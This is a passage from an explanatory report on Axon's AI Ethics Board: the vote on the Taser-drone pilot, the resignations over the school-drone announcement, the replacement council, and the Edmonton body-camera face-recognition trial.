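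### A year on one narrow use

In 2021, Axon told the board that it planned to develop Project ION, a Taser module that police could attach to a drone or robot. The board set up a subcommittee to do research, consult Axon's staff and draft recommendations. Several members thought some uses, such as controlling crowds at protests or patrolling the border, deserved no further consideration. According to Friedman and colleagues, the board reviewed only the use it found most compelling, which was to replace a gun when officers would be in danger if they got close to an armed person.

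The argument for this use depends on range. The Taser 7 reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually have to be closer to hit someone reliably. If the person is armed, officers may fire their guns instead. A drone could carry the Taser forward while the officers stayed back.

Members first designed a pilot program with every safeguard they thought necessary, and only then voted on whether it should go ahead. Their main conditions were:

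- A human would make each decision to fire. Nobody could give the drone a standing order, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun.
- The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that the law and the department's policy allowed its use.
- Officers would be at the scene and, unless it was unsafe, able to see both the drone and the suspect.
- Elected lawmakers would have to authorize the program. One member thought an internal police policy was enough.
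- Police would investigate every use and publish a report, and a public website would carry video of the incident.
- Axon would vet its customers and disable the device if they misused it.

Axon cooperated with all this. It proposed some basic safeguards, accepted that the board would publish a full report, and agreed to limit the pilot to the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It also agreed to fund a review of research on whether Tasers lead police to use more force. The reviewers, Jennifer Doleac and Maya Mikdash, found only three studies that addressed cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10 percent after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in their use of guns. The former members cited a December 2022 version of the review, so they may have voted without the finished results.

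### The vote

The board voted eight to four against the pilot in May 2022, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. Members voted on the assumption that Axon would adopt all the safeguards. Friedman, who chaired the meeting, called it "easily our most fraught ever" in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*.

The four members in favor pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year. They thought the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities, and some of them considered the need for lawmakers' approval especially important. Police members of the board described shootings in their own departments in which something like ION might have saved a life.

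The eight opponents took that benefit seriously but doubted that the safeguards would work in real police departments. Their main reasons were:

- **Weak enforcement.** Officers already use Tasers in ways their departments' policies forbid. Legal immunity protects many of them from lawsuits, and their employers almost always pay any damages.
- **Uneven departments.** Members had designed the pilot for an ideal department, but the country has about 18,000 police agencies, and their quality varies widely. A successful pilot could lead to sales to many of them.
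- **Limits on vetting.** Axon could check a department without knowing much about its officers. A study of Florida found that, in an average year, police agencies there employed just under 1,100 officers whom an agency had previously fired.
- **Neglected alternatives.** Some members feared that spending on expensive weapons would take money from other approaches, such as sending someone other than police to a person in a mental health crisis.

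Members also worried that operators who saw people only as figures on a screen would use force more readily. They disagreed about whether Axon would set a high standard for its competitors or make armed drones seem normal and open the way for products with fewer safeguards.

Both sides were voting on the same design and thought it could save lives, but they disagreed about how far to trust police departments to follow the rules. More safeguards from Axon would probably not have changed many votes, because most of the opponents' concerns were about things Axon could not control.

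### The school announcement

On June 2, 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Less than ten days earlier, a gunman had killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Balsamo (2022) reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* that Smith went public with the plan partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by how long police in Uvalde had taken to confront the gunman.

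Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers. The drones would sit in school ceilings, and a remote operator would fly them with help from the school's cameras. Smith envisioned 50 to 100 of them in a school, according to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*.

The pilot required officers at the scene, while the school drones relied on a remote operator and a network of cameras. Board members had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance, and they feared that schools would use the cameras to punish students for minor offenses. They also doubted that the drones would work. Many mass shooters wear body armor, which can defeat a Taser, and a drone cannot open a closed door, though Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors.

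The board had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use but had never evaluated that use or proposed safeguards for it. According to Friedman and colleagues, Axon told members about the new plan shortly before announcing it. Citron said they had two days to react. The members objected strongly, and Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

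### Who resigned

Nine members resigned on June 6: Friedman, Abd-Almageed, Brundage, Calo, Citron, Delsol, Harris, Lynch and McBride. None of them was a police representative. The three who stayed, Best, Beck and Stanley, had all led police agencies.

Some accounts, including the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), put the board's membership at thirteen. That press release also gives the eight-to-four vote, so one member may not have voted. The non-voter was probably Herdale, who later sat on the council that replaced the board.

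McBride had voted for the pilot, so the resignations were not simply a protest by members who opposed armed drones. She told The Record that the school plan "felt fanciful" and seemed like an emotional response. No full list of the votes is public, but if all eight opponents resigned along with McBride, the three police members must have cast the other votes in favor.

### Did Axon break its promise?

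In the statement the Policing Project published, the nine wrote that Axon had "bypassed" its commitment to consult them. They accepted that Axon was free to reject their advice. Calo said he was most disappointed that Axon had made its announcement before the board could fully explain its opposition. Members had only just begun writing their public report and had not yet given Axon their reasons for the vote. "What's the emergency?" Friedman asked, since even on Axon's own schedule the drones were a couple of years away.

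Smith replied that the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation". In a statement published in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), he called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date he had given was not a launch timeline. He admitted that Axon's passion for stopping mass shootings had led it "to move quickly". He also thought it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

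The announcement reads more like a product plan. Axon promised a working proof of concept in 2023 and "a full solution ready in 2024", according to Government Fleet. It had begun working with a partner on remote piloting, and its engineers were developing software to help operators aim.

Even if Smith's description is right, it is a weak defense of Axon. If the drone was only an idea, Axon was still "considering" it, and the first principle gave the board a chance to discuss it at that stage. If Axon had already decided to build the drone, it should have held the discussion before deciding.

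Two days was hardly a real opportunity to discuss armed drones in schools, when the board had needed more than a year for a narrower plan and Axon had not yet found workable answers to members' concerns about it. Axon's best defense is that members did get a brief chance to comment and that no launch had taken place. The former members also slightly overstated the principle when they wrote that Axon had promised to consult them before "such announcements or decisions", because it does not mention announcements.

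Axon apparently bypassed other advisers as well as the board. In a shareholder proposal quoted by The Markup, the Jubitz Family Foundation complained that Axon had not sought meaningful input from its Community Advisory Coalition or its vice president of community impact, the post Holloway took in 2020. Axon had set up the coalition in response to the board's advice.

### Taser drones after the pause

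Smith paused the project on Sunday, June 5, according to Fortune (2022), the day before the members published their statement, but his announcement already mentioned their withdrawal. The resignations and the public reaction temporarily stopped the project, which a year of the board's advice had not done.

By January 2023, Smith was announcing partnerships with drone companies at an Axon conference and talking to teachers and school boards about the idea. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September, the company told The Markup that it was still exploring Taser drones but had nothing for sale. It also estimated that police could have used such a drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal shootings, but did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

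Axon still wants to use Taser drones in schools. TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025), a summary of an October 2025 interview, describes drones that would wait on school rooftops and fly themselves to a shooter. Police would still decide whether to use force, as the board had wanted. By the time of the interview, Axon had missed its 2024 target.

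### The council that replaced the board

In September 2022, Axon announced the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, whose membership comes closer to what the coalition of civil rights groups had asked for in 2018. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists eight American members and seven British ones, including Herdale. At least two members, Jeff Taylor and Devon Simmons, have been in prison, and another, Bertha Purnell, lost a son to gun violence.

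The council has less independence than the board had, and the public knows less about its rules.

| | AI Ethics Board | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Friedman, an outside member, was chair | An Axon executive vice president led it in 2023 |
| Scope | New police technology with potentially substantial ethical risks | A limited number of early-stage products a year |
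| Published rules | Six operating principles | The Markup found none in September 2023 |
| Reports | The board's own reports, with recommendations to Axon | Annual reports published by Axon |

Axon describes the council as independent, but on its page about the council it doesn't promise to consult members about every product with serious ethical risks. Axon could therefore choose not to consult them about a product like the school drone without breaking any commitment on that page.

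Axon's reporting has improved since 2023, when The Markup looked for public reports and found none. Axon published a year-end report on the council for 2023. For 2024, it instead published a broader report that also covers its Community Impact Team.

The council still existed in April 2026. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists it as an advisory body that gives the company's directors "insight" into the responsible use of new technology and helps develop product reviews. On paper, at least, that link to the directors improves on the old operating principles. A separate committee of directors oversees how Axon governs AI.

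### Face recognition in Edmonton

On December 2, 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras with face recognition. In 2019, Axon had followed the board's advice not to put this technology on its cameras. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argued that the software had become much more accurate. He wrote that the trial was "not a launch" and that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the council. He did not say what the council had advised or whether its members supported the trial.

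About 50 officers took part. According to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, the system compared faces with a list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as being violent or likely to escape, and with another 724 people who had serious warrants. Officers received no alerts on the street, and trained staff reviewed possible matches later. Smith said Axon had set the system to avoid false matches even if it missed some people on the list. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

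Friedman objected that Axon had not published its evaluations and that local lawmakers had not debated the trial, though he did not object to running a pilot. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," he said. His criticism fits the facts fairly well. The Edmonton Police Commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 without objecting, but Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement. Axon also refused to name the company that supplied its face recognition software.

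In April 2026, CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* revealed that the supplier was Corsight AI. A "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week, and police had asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* noted that police in Essex, England, had paused their use of Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias.

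Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis. The police commission's chair, Ben Henderson, disagreed and said he expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further action.

Smith's phrase "not a launch" recalls his defense of the school drone as "an idea, not a product". A field trial can affect people before a product goes on sale. In Edmonton, the cameras scanned members of the public who had not agreed to take part, so consulting the board only before a launch would have been too late for them.

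### Calo's case for law

After the resignations, Abd-Almageed argued that companies should have to follow their ethics boards' decisions. "Ethics is good," Calo told The Markup. "But law needs to be a backstop." He argued that society uses law to decide what it forbids and requires, whereas a company can set ethical advice aside when it conflicts with making money. When the former members published their report on Project ION, Calo called for "specific rules" on how police use drones and other robots, according to the Policing Project.

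The drone case supports this argument. For the pilot, the board proposed that police get lawmakers' approval before using an armed drone. That requirement, if adopted, would have applied regardless of how Axon treated its advisers.

But a law also has to be clear about who must approve what, and when. In Alberta, the police had to submit a privacy assessment to the commissioner, McLeod. She said they also needed her approval before starting, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police said they did not need approval for a trial, and they went ahead while her office was still reviewing the assessment.
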